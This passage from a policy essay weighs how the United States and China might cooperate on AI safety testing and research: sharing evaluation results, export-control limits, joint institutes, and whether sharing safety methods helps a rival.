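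A pass or fail result is usually enough to trigger a warning. Exact scores for an unreleased model would reveal to the other country how far ahead its developer was, and the model's full answers could be as dangerous as the marking scheme. But with only a "pass", the other country would have to place a lot of trust in the testers. A proof like those FlashProve produces could show that the answers came from the right model, but not that the testers had tried hard to get dangerous ones. The other country could repeat the whole test itself only if the model's weights were open.

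Sharing a closed model is the riskiest step. Testers often need a version without its safeguards, because otherwise they measure the safeguards rather than what the model knows. A Chinese team testing an American model would then have a tool that its developer refuses to sell to anyone. The team could also collect the model's answers to train its own model. Handing over the weights would be riskier, since the developer could never be sure of getting every copy back.

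### What export controls allow

The law already makes some of these distinctions. Bucknall and colleagues note that academics who work with partners in a rival country may have to check them against sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Control List, the US government's catalogue of goods, software and technology that may need an export licence. American companies face further checks on foreign investment.

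American export rules generally exempt published information and basic research meant for publication, so a testing procedure posted online would normally need no licence. But showing unpublished controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in California can count as exporting it to China. The controls cover know-how for producing dangerous pathogens, so the questions used to test a model on biology could need a licence even if the testing procedure did not. They also cover some encryption software. That could affect verification research, which relies on cryptography, but publishing the source code usually avoids the restriction.

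The choice of partner also affects what can be shared. In 2025 the Commerce Department put the AI company Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. Zhipu executives had signed the scientists' statement in Beijing the year before. Americans can still discuss published research with people at such institutions, but they would need a licence to supply the institutions with controlled software or equipment for a joint project.

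The strictest limits apply to advanced chips and, since November 2026, have covered chips in data centres abroad. Placing a shared computing centre in Singapore or Geneva would therefore not be enough to exempt it from American law. The two governments would need either an explicit exemption or older chips that Chinese buyers can already get. In 1980 the United States used its export controls to withhold a seismic station that the Soviets had agreed to accept, so an accord that settles only the science may fail if export controls block the equipment. China's legal restrictions on taking data out of the country might also stop a Chinese laboratory from sharing its test results.

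### From exchanging notes to a joint institute

Proposals for cooperation range from an exchange of testing practices, which Bessent expected in November, to an institute with a shared staff. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied nuclear cooperation and found that sharing more complex safety technology required closer technical work and more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. By that standard, an exchange of practices is the natural place to start, although each side can limit what it describes to what it has already published.

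Joint testing is harder to fake. Daniel Castro, an analyst at the American technology policy organisation ITIF, argues in China Daily that the United States and China could do joint research, report incidents and attack AI systems to find their weaknesses without adopting the same laws, according to ITIF's summary of his article. He is right, since the American and British institutes have tested models together under different laws. But those two governments are allies that already share intelligence. American and Chinese testers would do better to begin with open-weight models, because neither side would have to give the other special access.

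Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the partners could use a shared computing centre to test methods of monitoring computing power for verification before anyone relied on them. This is the best argument for building one, because both countries already have computers for ordinary safety research. The centre would not need the newest chips, since a monitoring method that fails on old machines is unlikely to be worth trying on new ones.

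*Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?*, in The National Interest, makes the most ambitious proposal, an International AI Safety Institute modeled on IIASA, the East–West research institute founded in 1972. Washington and Beijing would fund it jointly, and researchers from around the world would work there. In a weaker version, each government would fund safety research at home and the two would hold a joint conference every year. The article argues that espionage never became a major problem at IIASA because the institute did no secret research, and that most research on making AI do what people want is also public.

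This reassurance is too strong. Fear of leaks, justified or not, helped persuade the Reagan administration to stop funding IIASA. Anthropic's decision to withhold evidence also shows that important safety research is not always public. An institute could avoid most secrets by studying only open-weight models, which lag behind the best closed ones. It would still have plenty to study, but it would usually encounter a new danger only after the leading companies had. Access to those companies' newest models would bring back the risks that an open institute was meant to avoid.

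These forms can also follow one another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China exchange information, set up secure channels between senior officials, and fund safety research and prototype verification methods before they formalise an agreement. The research would then help prepare for an agreement, a purpose that most of the 1972 projects lacked. But a government that opposes the final agreement would also have a reason to refuse the first exchange.

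### Engaging without spreading technology

RAND recommends talking to Chinese experts while avoiding most technical subjects. It suggests comparing risk management frameworks, the "red lines" at which a model becomes too dangerous, and what each country has learned from setting up safety institutions. The United States could benefit from these talks because, when RAND wrote in January 2025, China's three existing AI regulations all required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how such a system should work.

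RAND and Bucknall and colleagues therefore both favour protocols, but they disagree about verification, which is technical. Caution about technical work makes sense for interpretability, where nobody can predict what a discovery will lead to, but less sense for a cryptographic proof that an American company has already published. If the two countries avoid all technical work, they may agree on red lines with no way to tell whether a model has crossed one.

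One argument against sharing any safety research is that safety itself is useful to a rival. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage people to drive faster. A more reliable AI system is easier to put into a weapon or a power station, so helping China make its AI safer could strengthen its armed forces, or lead it to trust systems that still fail. On this view, even a safety method that does not make AI more capable may be worth withholding.

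Faster progress in AI capabilities strengthens the argument. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, with 2 as the central figure. At twice the earlier rate, a six-month lead represents as much progress as a one-year lead used to. A secret that saves a rival a few months therefore matters more than it did when RAND warned about such leads.

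But the seatbelt argument also supports sharing, because an accident with Chinese AI could harm Americans, and China may deploy a system whether or not it is safe. Withholding a method makes sense only if the lack of it would delay deployment, rather than just make deployment more dangerous. The Corson panel, which studied leaks to the Soviet Union, would also have asked whether the rival could get the method elsewhere. That test gives no reason to withhold a procedure for running volunteer trials, which any competent statistician in Beijing could write, but it might justify withholding an unpublished technique for getting much better work out of a model.

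A different objection is that the more open side learns less than it gives. American scientists can speak fairly freely, while the Chinese government can choose its delegates and tell them what to say. There is some historical evidence for this, since Chinese authorities withheld flu samples and Soviet officials repeatedly asked for access that they would not give in return. But the more open side also has less left to reveal, because it has already published more. Suppose each country has 100 useful findings, and the Americans have already published 80 of theirs and the Chinese 30. If each shares half of what remains, the Americans give 10 findings and receive 35.

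Only the Chinese know what their other 70 findings are, so if they share five and say that is half, the Americans have made a bad bargain and may never find out. It is also unclear which country is more open in AI. Leading Chinese companies publish the weights of models that compete with closed American ones. The Americans would learn most from what China does not publish, such as incident reports and the results of its government's tests. They could make the exchange fairer by asking for those first and by sharing in small steps, so that either side can stop the exchange.
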